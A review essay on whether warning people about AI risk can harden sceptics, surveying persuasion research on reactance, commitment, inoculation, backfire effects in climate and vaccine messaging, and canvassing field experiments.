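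Tormala and Petty describe studies by Rucker and Petty in which people tried and failed to resist a very compelling message. They ended up more confident in their new view than people who had changed their minds just as much without trying to resist. Giving a determined sceptic the best available argument can therefore make her more certain of her original view if she resists it successfully, or of the new view if she doesn't.

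Greater certainty doesn't always make a view harder to change. In three experiments, *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) found that certainty amplifies an attitude's existing tendencies, strengthening one-sided attitudes but weakening mixed ones. Someone who is sure of her mixed views about AI may be more open to argument, while someone who is sure that the subject is nonsense will be less open.

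### Doubt as a reason to speak louder

*When in Doubt, Shout!*, a 2010 paper by David Gal and Derek Rucker, reports that losing an argument can make people more vocal. It starts from a case study by the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues, who infiltrated a cult that expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, the cult's members began to seek converts.

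The science writer Yong (2010) describes the three experiments in *When in doubt, shout*. In the first, 88 students wrote down their views on animal testing, half of them with their non-dominant hand, which left them less confident in what they had written. When the students then had to persuade someone else, the less confident ones wrote significantly longer messages. The effect disappeared if they had first listed their own favourite books, cities and songs, perhaps because this reminded them of who they were. Listing their parents' favourites did not remove the effect.

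In the second experiment, 151 people recalled times when they had felt either certain or full of doubt, and then imagined persuading someone to share their diet. Those who had recalled doubt wrote more and spent longer writing, but only if their diet was important to them. In the third, 106 students who preferred Macs to PCs made their case to an imaginary PC user. Doubt increased their effort only when they expected the PC user to be open-minded.

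These experiments don't show that an advocate who weakens a sceptic's confidence makes that sceptic more vocal. Nobody argued with the participants, whose confidence fell because of awkward handwriting or an unrelated memory. They also wrote their messages because the researchers had asked them to, so the experiments measured effort at a set task and not a decision to campaign. The samples were small as well. The first experiment split 88 students by which hand they wrote with and by type of list, which probably left about 22 in each combination, so its result needs a larger replication.

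If people become more active both when they successfully resist an argument and when it makes them doubt, then every challenge produces a more active opponent and no result could count against the theory. Gal and Rucker's findings reduce the problem a little, because doubt had this effect only when the belief mattered to people and the audience might listen. The fifth experiment by Velez and Liu is a better check. People read a real argument against a belief they cared about, and the civil rebuttal reduced their willingness to defend their position, whereas the theory predicts an increase.

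### Public acts that bind people

A person may also become an opponent because of what she says during the argument. Psychologists call an act a commitment if it binds the person to later behaviour. Isenberg and Brauer's *Commitment and Consistency* reviews research on what makes such acts more binding. A public act binds more than a private one, because others can hold the person to it, and doing something binds more than going along passively. People also feel more bound by acts they chose freely or cannot take back.

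Kiesler and Sakumura (1966), in *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, tested the role of free choice. They paid people different amounts to do something consistent with their existing beliefs, and later gave everyone a strong argument against those beliefs. The people who were paid more resisted the argument less. Presumably they could attribute their action to the pay, while the others had only their own convictions to explain it.

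Kiesler and other colleagues followed with a 1971 field study, "Commitment and the boomerang effect", of people who had signed a petition and then met an attack on their position. The idea is that someone who has just taken a public stand has more to lose by backing down, so an attack may drive her further into it. The order matters for an advocate because the attack falls on someone who is already committed. This single study would need a modern replication before anyone relied on it.

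Suppose the acquaintance tells six friends that fear of AI is a cult. She has said it publicly and freely, and can't easily take it back. An advocate who presses her at that moment is asking her to back down in front of them. If the two had talked alone, she could have said something equally rude and soon forgotten it.

An advocate can reduce reactance by saying "you are free to refuse." According to Isenberg and Brauer, this also makes people who agree to a small request more likely to agree to a larger one later, because they feel that they chose freely. If the same process works for refusals, a listener who freely says no in front of others may feel more bound by her refusal. This is a guess, since most of the research they review is about getting people to donate, save energy or buy things, and little of it covers how people become attached to opposing a cause.

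### Whether a clumsy first explanation spoils later ones

Some people who worry about AI fear a slower kind of damage, which they call "idea inoculation". A friend explains the danger badly, and the listener hears a crude version, such as robots that wake up and hate us, and dismisses it. When she later meets a careful argument, she takes it for the same thing and stops listening. On this view, a clumsy explanation is worse than none, because it ruins a better advocate's chance to persuade her.

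The name comes from work by the American psychologist William McGuire in the early 1960s. He proposed that people can become resistant to persuasion roughly as a vaccine protects against disease. When they easily fight off a weak attack on a belief, they gain the motivation and ability to fight off a stronger one. A psychology textbook from eCampusOntario gives the example of telling a girl why her friends might want her to smoke, so that she has answers ready when they try to persuade her.

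McGuire's experiments supported this. Vogel and Wanke report that people who had received the inoculation treatment, a weak version of the other side's case, resisted a later attack considerably better than people who had met only the attack. People who had instead received arguments in favour of their belief did no better than those who had received nothing.

Researchers now use the method against misinformation. CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* describes its two parts: a warning that someone is about to try to manipulate you, and a weakened dose of the misinformation together with a persuasive refutation.

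A clumsy explanation of AI risk has neither of these parts. The advocate does not warn his listener against himself, and he doesn't refute his own argument. He supplies only the weak dose, and whether it protects her depends on whether she refutes it herself. The person best placed to inoculate her is a critic of AI safety, who can tell her what the worriers will say and why they are wrong before she has met one. (Even this can go wrong for the critic, since the eCampusOntario textbook cautions that such warnings may boomerang.)

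McGuire showed that people can learn to defend a belief they already hold. His theory therefore fits an engineer who is confident that her work is safe better than a listener who has never thought about whether AI could be dangerous and so has no belief to defend.

Tormala and Petty distinguish their account from McGuire's partly because theirs also covers cases in which resisting an argument weakens the attitude. In their experiments, people who resisted an argument they believed to be weak became no more certain of their attitude. If the acquaintance can tell that her friend explained the danger badly, she should still wonder how a better explanation would go. She could become more certain of her original view if she takes the bad explanation for the best one available. That is more likely if the person giving it is a well-known researcher, or introduces it as the argument that convinces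 all the experts. If this reasoning is right, an amateur who says "I'm explaining this badly, but other people do it better" would do less harm.

The remaining part of idea inoculation, in which the listener mistakes a good argument for the bad one she remembers, is a claim about memory and attention that does not come from McGuire. It is quite plausible, since most teachers have probably met students who stop listening because they think they already know the topic. But repeated contact with an idea can also make it seem more familiar and less absurd, in which case the clumsy friend would have made the listener more receptive to a better advocate.

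*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* uses McGuire's theory for a different purpose, to argue that people learn more about how AI systems fail by experiencing the failures than by hearing about them. Its author calls this use of the theory "empirically untested in the AI domain" (2026). The claim that bad explanations of AI risk make good ones less persuasive is also untested.

Researchers could test the claim with a fairly simple experiment. They would give one group a clumsy explanation, a second group a good one and a third group none, then present the same careful argument to everyone a month later. The clumsy explanation would have spoiled the later argument only if people who heard it ended up less concerned than those who heard nothing. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, all of whom agreed to a second conversation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference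 of a tenth of a standard deviation.

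## Message experiments on climate, vaccines and nuclear risk

The belief that warnings can make sceptics more sceptical comes largely from experiments on climate change and vaccines. Between 2010 and 2017, several teams reported that a message had the opposite of its intended effect on part of its audience, but larger tests have mostly failed to find this.

Some of these reports concern a backfire effect, a boomerang effect on factual belief in which people read a correction and end up believing the falsehood more. Others concern support for a policy or intention to act. A message can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another.

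### Climate stories and Republican readers

For *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (2011), Hart and Nisbet recruited 240 adults at a mall in rural upstate New York. A third of them read nothing. The rest read an invented news story about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors. The story included names and photographs of eight farmers at risk, who lived nearby in one version and in Georgia or France in the other. Everyone then answered three questions about government action on climate change, which together measured policy support on a scale from 3 to 21.

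On average, neither version changed support, but the story about distant farmers raised it among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans. The published coefficients imply a fall of about 1.7 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, for a moderately partisan Republican. The story about local farmers had little effect on Republicans. Hart and Nisbet suggest that Republicans look for reasons to discount a message about climate change, and that they found one in the fact that the victims were in France. Republicans who read about distant farmers did identify with them less than Republicans who read about local ones, while Democrats identified about equally with both.

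A fall of 0.4 standard deviations is about four times the typical effect in Coppock's persuasion experiments. It comes from a study with about 80 people per group, only some of them Republicans. In a study that small, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to be overestimates. The figure for Republicans also depends partly on how Democrats answered, because the analysis assumed that the story's effect changed steadily across the party scale. The boomerang effect may be real, but it is probably smaller than the published estimate.

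*Boomerangs versus Javelins* (Zhou, 2016) tested climate messages on a national sample of 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents in March 2014. Participants read either one of eight paragraphs calling for action on climate change or a single sentence asking them to consider it as a political issue. Each paragraph linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or preparing for natural disasters, and was attributed to a fictional former congressman, either a Democrat or a Republican.

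None of the eight paragraphs persuaded people. Compared with the control group, people who read one were more opposed to government action and less willing to act themselves. They were also less ambivalent, which Zhou interprets as greater certainty. These effects were two to three times as large among the third of the sample most interested in politics, and people with little interest in politics hardly reacted.

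The result on certainty makes this one of the few message experiments to report hardening as well as a change of view. However, the 478 participants were split into nine groups of about 53, so a single paragraph would need to shift opinion by almost 0.4 standard deviations to be reliably distinguished from chance. All eight paragraphs failed in the same way, but Zhou compared them all with the same control group. If that group happened to contain unusually pro-environment Republicans, every paragraph would have seemed to backfire.

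Surveys seem to show the same pattern, though they are weaker evidence. Hart and Nisbet cite polls in which better-educated Democrats saw climate change as a greater threat than less-educated Democrats did, while the reverse was true among Republicans. The gap between the parties on whether humans cause warming grew from 16 to 29 percentage points between 2003 and 2008, as scientists were becoming more certain. Information might have hardened Republicans' views, but educated people also tend to follow politics, and Republican politicians were telling their voters that the problem was exaggerated. Hart and Nisbet also cite research suggesting that parties' positions come mainly from party leaders.

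### Telling people that scientists agree

Many climate campaigners use the message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *A Research Agenda for Climate Change Communication and Public Opinion* (Druckman, Bayes and Bolsen, 2019) describes an experiment in which Yanni Ma, Graham Dixon and Jay Hmielowski tested whether this message provokes reactance. The 661 participants, from an online panel, read the 97 per cent message, a message saying only that human-caused climate change is happening, or nothing. The 97 per cent message increased feelings of being manipulated only among Republicans and independents who already doubted climate change. Among these doubters, greater reactance was associated with lower belief in climate change, lower perceived risk and less support for policies to combat it.

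Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported that their message lowered policy support by annoying people, but they did not report its total effect on policy support, as Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) point out in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*. The loss through annoyance alone falls short of a boomerang effect, because the same message can also raise support by informing people. If a message takes away 0.2 points through annoyance and adds 0.3 by informing, support still rises by 0.1.

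Sander van der Linden and two colleagues responded to Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski with data from 6,301 American adults, some of whom had read the consensus message. They found no reactance, even among conservatives, and the message raised support for climate policy. Their experiment was not an exact replication, and they had collected the data before Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski ran theirs. Druckman and colleagues suspect that timing explains part of the disagreement. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski ran their smaller study in 2017, just after an exceptionally warm February and the inauguration of a president who denied climate change, when sceptics may have felt more embattled. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart later tried both designs and found more reactance, mainly among Republicans.

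Some conservatives probably feel pushed by these messages. Rode and colleagues have the best data on whether this turns them against the message. They combined 20 American experiments on consensus messages, with 19,200 participants, and compared the results with those of other attempts to change climate attitudes, such as appeals to emotion or morality. All the experiments had a control group that received no climate message. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A boomerang effect would be negative.

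| Group | Consensus messages | Other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.06 (−0.003 to 0.13) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Moderates | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.14) | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) |
| Liberals | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.16) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |

All six averages are positive but small. Consensus messages seem to work slightly less well on conservatives, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and 20 samples are too few to settle it.

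An average across studies could miss a setting in which the messages boomerang, so Rode and colleagues also estimated the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. For conservatives reading consensus messages, it runs from −0.06 to 0.19, and for the other attempts, from −0.07 to 0.22. A slight boomerang effect in a new setting would therefore be no surprise, but one as large as Hart and Nisbet's published coefficients imply would be far outside these ranges.

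The experiments in this meta-analysis date from 2019 or earlier, covered only Americans, and measured mostly beliefs and perceived risk. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large group of colleagues published a test of eleven messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text about the effects of climate change made people more willing to share climate information on social media, but it also made them do less of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Doing less of the task is not opposition to climate action, and some readers may have concluded that a few trees would make no difference.

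It is also unclear why conservatives sometimes resist climate messages. Most researchers say that conservatives are defending a conclusion they want to reach. Druckman and colleagues point out that someone who only wants the truth would react the same way if she distrusted climate scientists, and that few experiments can distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to advocates because a trusted speaker might persuade a distrustful listener but would do little to persuade one who is defending a preferred conclusion.

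### Corrections of vaccine myths

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues published the best-known vaccine experiment in 2014. They gave 1,759 American parents either an unrelated text or one of four messages in favour of the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. One message explained that there is no evidence that the vaccine causes autism. Parents who read it believed less in the link, but those among them who had viewed vaccines least favourably beforehand became less inclined to vaccinate a future child.

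This was a boomerang effect on intention rather than a backfire effect, because the false belief weakened as intended. The parents may have conceded the point about autism and then thought of their other worries. The equivalent in a conversation would be a listener who accepts the advocate's facts but leaves less willing to act on them.

Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a similar pattern for the influenza vaccine in 2015, and Guess and Coppock count this as a successful replication. Two years later Haglin repeated the influenza experiment and did not find the pattern. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), a blog post, lists Haglin's paper among more than a dozen that failed to find backfire effects. Some of the researchers who first reported the effect are among these later papers' authors.

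Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017), in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, gave 585 parents either a correction of the myth that vaccines cause autism or a passage about feeding birds. The correction made parents less likely to believe that vaccines have serious side effects, but no less likely to believe in the link with autism. In the Nyhan experiment, the correction did reduce belief in that link, so the beliefs that a correction changes can differ from study to study. Reavis and colleagues also asked some parents to reflect on their most important values first, an exercise meant to make people less defensive. It didn't help with parents who disliked vaccines, and may have made them less willing to vaccinate.

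Another explanation for backfire effects is faulty memory rather than defensiveness. Correcting a myth usually requires repeating it, and people may later remember the myth but forget that it was false. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, tested for this by questioning people immediately after a correction and again seven days later. Some participants read a list of vaccine myths and facts, some saw an infographic comparing the risks of diseases and vaccines, and some saw pictures of sick children. A control group read unrelated health information.

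A week later, those who had read the myths and facts believed more strongly than the control group in side effects and in a link between vaccines and autism, and they were less willing to vaccinate. Pluviano and others reported the same pattern in 2019. If this were generally true, an advocate who said "you may have heard that this is science fiction, but..." could do harm that nobody would notice at the time.

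*Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports that a later attempt to reproduce these results failed for both the myths and the frightening pictures. It also notes that the 2017 experiment measured people's vaccine attitudes beforehand but left those answers out of the analysis. They would have helped show whether the groups already differed by chance.

### Compulsory vaccination

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could study vaccine mandates, which threaten freedom more than a forceful text does. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, combined surveys with two experiments in Germany and the United States, with 4,629 participants in all. The surveys are correlational, so they can show what sort of person prefers voluntary vaccination but not how a mandate affects that person. In the experiments, the researchers varied the policy, and they concluded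 that reactance to a mandate can make people less willing to get an influenza vaccination and to take other precautions against COVID-19, neither of which the mandate covered. In Bessarabova's recycling experiment, by contrast, a forceful text did not turn students against energy conservation.

*Reactance revisited* (Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm, 2021) compared reactions to vaccine mandates and vaccine shortages in a German sample of 973 people and an American one of 1,394. People who did not want the vaccine reacted more strongly against a mandate, which limited their freedom to refuse it, while people who wanted it reacted more strongly against a shortage, which limited their freedom to get it. In both cases, those who felt more reactance were more inclined to act against the restriction. That inclination is closer to organised opposition than what most experiments measure. But the people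 most inclined to protest may also have been angrier to begin with, and nobody checked whether they later protested.

*Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* reports four American studies with the opposite result. In the first, 299 people said how likely they were to get vaccinated with and without a requirement. Because they answered both questions, they could see the comparison and may have given the answer that seemed sensible. A requirement also gives people a practical reason to comply. Someone may resent a rule and vote against the politician who made it, but still intend to obey it, so both sets of findings could be right.

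None of this applies directly to a conversation, because nobody at a dinner can compel an acquaintance to do anything. But an advocate who calls for a ban on some kinds of AI research is proposing to restrict the people who do that research, and an engineer might find the proposal far more threatening than the advocate's tone.

### The Nevada Initiative

Researchers have run far fewer message experiments on nuclear risk than on climate or vaccines. They did closely study a real advertising campaign in Nevada, but it had no random assignment or control group.

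From 1987 the US government considered only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles north of Las Vegas, as a site for the country's most radioactive waste. Nevadans opposed the plan by about four to one. *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), an article in a newsletter critical of the public relations industry, describes the American Nuclear Energy Council's campaign to change their minds. From October 1991, a popular former sportscaster told Nevadans in television advertisements that the waste was safe to move and store. In one, a train rammed a truck carrying a waste cask, and the cask survived. In its internal plan, the campaign called the advertisements "air cover" and proposed training government scientists as a "truth response team" and hiring local reporters to put the industry's case to their colleagues.

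Three weeks after the advertisements began, the industry's own pollsters found that 72.4 per cent of Nevadans had seen them. The share of people who would have voted against the site was 73.8 per cent, almost exactly the same as before the campaign. Viewers' own accounts did suggest a boomerang effect, since 32 per cent said the advertisements had made them less supportive of the site and fewer than 15 per cent said more supportive.

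The simplest explanation is that most of the 32 per cent were already opponents who disliked the advertisements and used the survey to say so. The accounts of movement recruits in *Micromobilization* also suggest that people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Still, some of these Nevadans could have become firmer opponents without changing their vote. A yes-or-no question about voting can't show this, but a control group or a question about certainty might have revealed it.

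A utility executive then leaked the campaign documents. A vice-president of the council had testified that the advertisements were meant only to inform and educate the public. Newspapers and television stations contrasted this testimony with the plan to win Nevadans over, and state officials attacked the campaign for weeks. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied the sportscaster as "Ron Ditto", and a restaurant advertised its tomatoes by putting one through the same crash tests as the waste casks. The council stopped the campaign. In a university survey in June 1992, nearly 41 per cent of people said the advertisements had reduced their trust in the waste programme, and 3.3 per cent said the advertisements had increased it. By then they had also heard about the leak, so the advertisements alone may not have caused the loss of trust.

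In *The Nevada initiative* (1993), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C.K. Mertz of the research firm Decision Research called the campaign a fiasco. They blamed its managers for misunderstanding the controversy and for attempting a covert manipulation that was exposed. Above all, they said, the public did not trust the industry enough to believe what it said about risk.

The campaign does not seem to have increased opposition to the site. WISE News Communique (1994), an anti-nuclear newsletter, concluded that the campaign had backfired, and reported a later poll in which almost 30 per cent of Nevadans said the advertisements had made them less supportive. But 69 per cent opposed the site in that poll, a share that had stayed fairly steady for several years.

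The Nevada Initiative also differs from risk advocacy because its sponsors had money at stake and were playing down a danger that their audience thought was real. They were more like someone speaking for an AI company who tells a worried public that AI is harmless than an advocate who warns a friend. The leak is more relevant to advocates, because a listener could also turn against a friend after learning that a seemingly casual chat had followed a plan.

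### Fifty-two corrections

The phrase "backfire effect" became popular after a 2010 paper by Nyhan and Reifler. Participants read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, and some of the articles also corrected it. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did.

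Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, applied the same idea to many more topics. Poynter (2016) describes their early results, from 8,100 people and 36 topics. A correction backfired on only one topic, the Iraqi weapons, and a simpler wording did not backfire. By the final version, Wood and Porter had tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people in five experiments. They report that no correction backfired, even though they had deliberately chosen polarised issues where backfire might be expected.

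Corrections usually worked for people of every political leaning. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), beliefs moved significantly towards the facts on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives. Sharing the ideology of the politician being corrected made only a small difference.

This is strong evidence about facts that someone can look up, such as whether inspectors found weapons, but weaker evidence about risk advocacy. The claim that advanced AI could kill everyone is a forecast, which a listener can reject without denying any established fact. The vaccine experiments also suggest that a person may accept a correction and still keep the opinion that the false belief had supported.

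### Three experiments on opinions

Guess and Coppock tested both opinions and factual beliefs on disputed policy issues. Several numbers in their article were wrong, and *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects them without changing any conclusion. The figures below include the corrections.

In June 2016, soon after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, a national sample of 2,122 Americans saw either graphs about gun laws and gun deaths or no graphs. The graphs came from an invented academic article, and some supported stricter laws while others supported looser ones. In a second experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. In a third, 686 people with clear views on the death penalty read two research summaries about whether it deters crime.

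The table shows how people responded to information that went against their views. A boomerang effect would appear as a negative number for people who initially opposed a policy and a positive number for those who initially supported it. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Policy and measure | People against it, shown the case for it | People for it, shown the case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws (percentage points in favour) | +2 (4) | −7 (2) |
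| Higher minimum wage (seven-point scale) | +0.77 (0.21) | −0.48 (0.16) |
| Death penalty (seven-point scale, per summary) | +0.07 (0.06) | −0.33 (0.08) |

All six figures are in the direction of persuasion, and four are clearly larger than chance would produce. Across all the comparisons in the paper, including some in which people saw information on their own side, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, and the exception was tiny. The estimates are not independent, because each person answered two questions, so this tally is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were. When Guess and Coppock recontacted participants in the minimum wage and death penalty experiments at least ten days later, the effects had shrunk but had not reversed.

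These experiments give weaker evidence on whether speaking is better than silence. Only the gun experiment had a large group that saw nothing. There, opponents of stricter laws who saw evidence in favour became 2 points more supportive, but with a standard error of 4, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 10. In the minimum wage experiment, the main comparison group watched one video from each side, and only 93 people watched neutral videos. Compared with those 93, opponents who saw two videos in favour still became about 0.43 points more supportive, though this figure is rough because the group was so small. Every group in the death penalty experiment received some information, so people who read two inconclusive studies served as a rough substitute for a group that saw nothing.

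Guess and Coppock also used machine learning to estimate the effect on each participant from characteristics such as age, party and strength of opinion. Of those shown positive information, 93 per cent had a positive estimated effect, and none of the estimates with the wrong sign was clearly different from zero. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports that the share was between 97.7 and 99.6 per cent in repeated runs with current software. Because these estimates are predictions for types of people, they would not identify an individual who reacted badly for reasons unrelated to the measured characteristics.

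The three experiments also leave open what happens when the two sides insult each other, which Velez and Liu later tested.

### Boomerang effects that survive

The larger tests give good reason to doubt that warnings and corrections usually turn people, even sceptics, against a cause. The remaining reports of backlash involve certain outcomes and groups, such as Republicans who follow politics closely or parents who already distrust vaccines. Some of these effects are probably real. A party supporter has an identity to protect and an anxious parent has a decision to make, so both have more reason to resist than someone giving an opinion about a policy she rarely thinks about.

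Other boomerang effects are probably false positives. A researcher who looks at five kinds of people and four outcomes makes 20 comparisons. If the message had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one statistically significant boomerang effect would be about 40 per cent. Most of the early findings came from such subgroups. Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance which subgroup they expect to react badly. Hart and Nisbet did predict a boomerang effect among Republicans, which makes their finding more credible, although they tested it on a small sample.

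Few of these studies measure actual behaviour. Hart and Nisbet acknowledge that they measured policy preferences, not voting or campaigning. They do mention one field study in which households that were already very efficient began to use more energy after an appeal to save it. That is a boomerang effect, but those households had probably relaxed after learning that their neighbours used more than they did, rather than come to oppose saving energy.

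One vaccine experiment comes closer to measuring political action. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, researchers asked participants during the American measles outbreak of 2018–2019 whether they would send a letter supporting vaccination to a state representative. This measures only support, so if a message reduced the number of letters, the people who didn't send one might have been bored or busy rather than opposed to vaccination. To detect new opponents, the researchers would also have had to offer a letter against vaccination and count how many people sent it.

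## Field experiments with face-to-face persuasion

Political scientists have also sent canvassers to the homes of randomly chosen voters, then surveyed both those voters and the ones not chosen. One of these experiments, from the 2008 American presidential election, is the strongest evidence so far that a conversation can push people away from a cause.

### 56,000 voters in Wisconsin

Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, analysed a liberal organisation's attempt to win votes for Barack Obama in Wisconsin. The organisation picked 56,000 people it considered persuadable, each the only registered voter at their address, and chose half of them at random for a visit in October 2008. The canvasser asked what issue mattered most to the voter and whom they supported. Unless the voter already strongly supported a candidate, the canvasser then gave a speech of about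 ten sentences, which attacked John McCain's economic record before praising Obama's plans. If nobody was home, the canvasser left a leaflet.

Within two weeks a polling firm tried to phone everyone, without mentioning the visits, and completed 12,442 interviews. The response rate was 22.2 per cent whether or not people had been chosen for a visit, but the visits changed who responded. Those chosen for a visit were 3.9 percentage points less likely to respond if they had voted in none of the previous nine elections, and 2.9 points more likely if they had voted in four.

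Refusing to talk to a pollster is a form of avoidance, and this is one of the few studies to measure it as behaviour. But the effect on non-voters is surprisingly large. Canvassers spoke to only about 20 per cent of the people on their lists. If that rate also held for non-voters, and only the conversations mattered, each conversation cut the chance of a survey response by about 20 percentage points (3.9 divided by 0.20). Only about 21 per cent of non-voters who were not visited took part in the survey, so nearly everyone who spoke to a canvasser would have had to refuse, unless people who answer the door are also much more likely to answer the phone. The leaflets may also have put some people off, or chance may have exaggerated the effect.

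The visits may also have reduced support for Obama. Among people who answered the survey, those chosen for a visit were 1.6 points less likely to back him, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Bailey and colleagues used several methods to account for people who had not answered. Their eight estimates ranged from a loss of 1.55 points to 1.88, and five of the confidence intervals excluded zero. All eight estimates come from the same interviews, so they are not independent evidence.

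The loss seemed larger among people who had voted in no more than two of the nine elections. The estimate for them was 3.7 points by one method, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.2, and 2.7 points by another, which was not statistically significant.

### How missing answers distort the result

Chance made the two groups of 28,000 comparable, but not the people in them who answered the survey, because the visits affected who answered.

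In an invented example, 220 out of every 1,000 people answer the phone, and 128 of those, or 58.2 per cent, support Obama. Suppose the visits change nobody's vote but annoy four Obama supporters into ignoring the pollster, while four McCain supporters who would have ignored the call decide to answer it. Obama's share in the survey falls to 124 out of 220, or 56.4 per cent. That drop of 1.8 points is about what Bailey and colleagues found. The survey could also understate the damage, if the people who stopped answering because of the visits were mostly those who had turned against Obama.

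Bailey and colleagues showed that their survey data had this kind of bias by looking at turnout, which they could check in public records for all 56,000 people. The visits had almost no effect on turnout across the full group (a rise of 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4), but seemed to raise it by 1.5 points among survey respondents alone.

The most precise estimate, a loss of 1.88 points with an interval from 0.79 to 2.94, comes from multiple imputation. This method fills in each missing answer with a prediction based on facts such as the person's age, neighbourhood and voting history. It assumes that people who did not answer would have replied like similar people who did, which would be wrong if some voters hung up because they were angry. About 78 per cent of the answers behind this estimate are predictions. The interval is narrower than the one for the real answers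 alone, but that extra precision depends on the assumption.

The analysis also doesn't show what the lost supporters thought afterwards, because it counted undecided people together with McCain's supporters. Someone who went from leaning towards Obama to being unsure counted as a loss, the same as someone who switched sides, and neither is a committed opponent. Nobody followed these voters to see whether the effect lasted until election day.

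Bailey and colleagues conclude that the visits almost certainly did not increase support and possibly reduced it, which seems fair. They add that the setting was unusual. The subjects were 55 on average and lived in single-voter households in a swing state, where several campaigns had probably been contacting them for weeks.

### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how people vote in general elections is zero, whereas it should be negative if canvassing usually drove voters away.

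For personal contact within two months of a general election, the estimated average effect on the people reached was a gain of 0.58 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). On the same basis, the analysis puts the effect of the Wisconsin visits at a loss of 9.4 points (interval −19.8 to 1.0).

The interval around the Wisconsin estimate is so wide that the estimate gets only about 1 per cent of the weight in the average. A result that far below the average would turn up by chance about once in 30 tries, and the analysis contains 25 estimates. So the Wisconsin backlash could be a fluke, although voters there may really have reacted worse than voters elsewhere.

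Before Kalla and Broockman added their own experiments, the eight existing studies of personal contact close to an election averaged a loss of 2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Those studies alone might reasonably have suggested a small backlash. Most of the apparent loss disappeared with the new experiments, which were run with an experienced canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016 and contained about ten times as much statistical information.

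Their design also handled missing answers better. Voters joined an online survey before canvassers knocked on all their doors. The canvassers gave some people the political message and others a placebo, a short chat on another subject. The researchers compared only people who had come to the door, so they did not have to guess who would have talked to a canvasser.

Unlike the Wisconsin script, these scripts told each voter, "How you vote is a personal decision," a difference that should matter according to reactance theory. But nobody randomised that line, and the Wisconsin canvass also took place in another state, eight years earlier and with a different organisation, so the line may not have contributed to the better result.

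Campaigns did sometimes persuade people. A canvass six weeks before a Philadelphia mayoral primary, in which voters can't just follow their party, raised support for one candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio, visits in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 points, but the effect had vanished by election day. If the effect of a bad visit fades as quickly, the annoyed voters in Wisconsin may have returned to their earlier views before they voted.

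Kalla and Broockman found no group that reliably responded differently from the rest. They excluded findings about subgroups that researchers had picked after seeing the data, which is good practice but means that their synthesis does not test the Wisconsin result on infrequent voters. The most negative estimate in their analysis is a loss of 30 points, from a 2009 canvassing study by Arceneaux and Kolodny. Its interval runs from a loss of 60 points to a gain of 0.4, so we can learn very little from it.

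Voting is also an odd comparison for risk advocacy, because people in a general election have heard about the candidates for months and most have a party to follow. A listener who has never thought about a danger may be easier to persuade, and perhaps also easier to put off.

### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is the best-tested alternative to reciting a script. Canvassers hold long doorstep conversations in which they listen without judging and both people tell stories from their own lives. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three randomised trials with 6,869 people, one on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants and two on attitudes towards transgender people.

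The conversation about immigrants went roughly like this:

1. The canvasser asked the voter's view on a policy, and what she saw as the considerations on each side.
2. The canvasser showed interest in her answer and did not criticise it, however hostile it was.
3. The canvasser told her about an immigrant he knew, or about himself if he was one, and asked about her own experience with immigrants.
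4. He asked her about a time when someone had shown her compassion when she really needed it.
5. He asked questions that led her to say for herself what these stories implied for immigrants.
6. Only then did he correct common misconceptions and explain why he supported the policy.
7. He asked whether the conversation had changed her view, and why.

The idea is that people resist persuasion partly because giving in would mean admitting that they were wrong or had been manipulated. A story is harder to argue with than a claim, and people who draw the conclusion themselves don't have to give in to anyone.

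An earlier trial in South Florida, *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), found that one conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The effect was 0.16 standard deviations across everyone who came to the door. The trial reached only 501 people and tested the conversation as a whole, so it could not show which part worked.

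### Removing one part at a time

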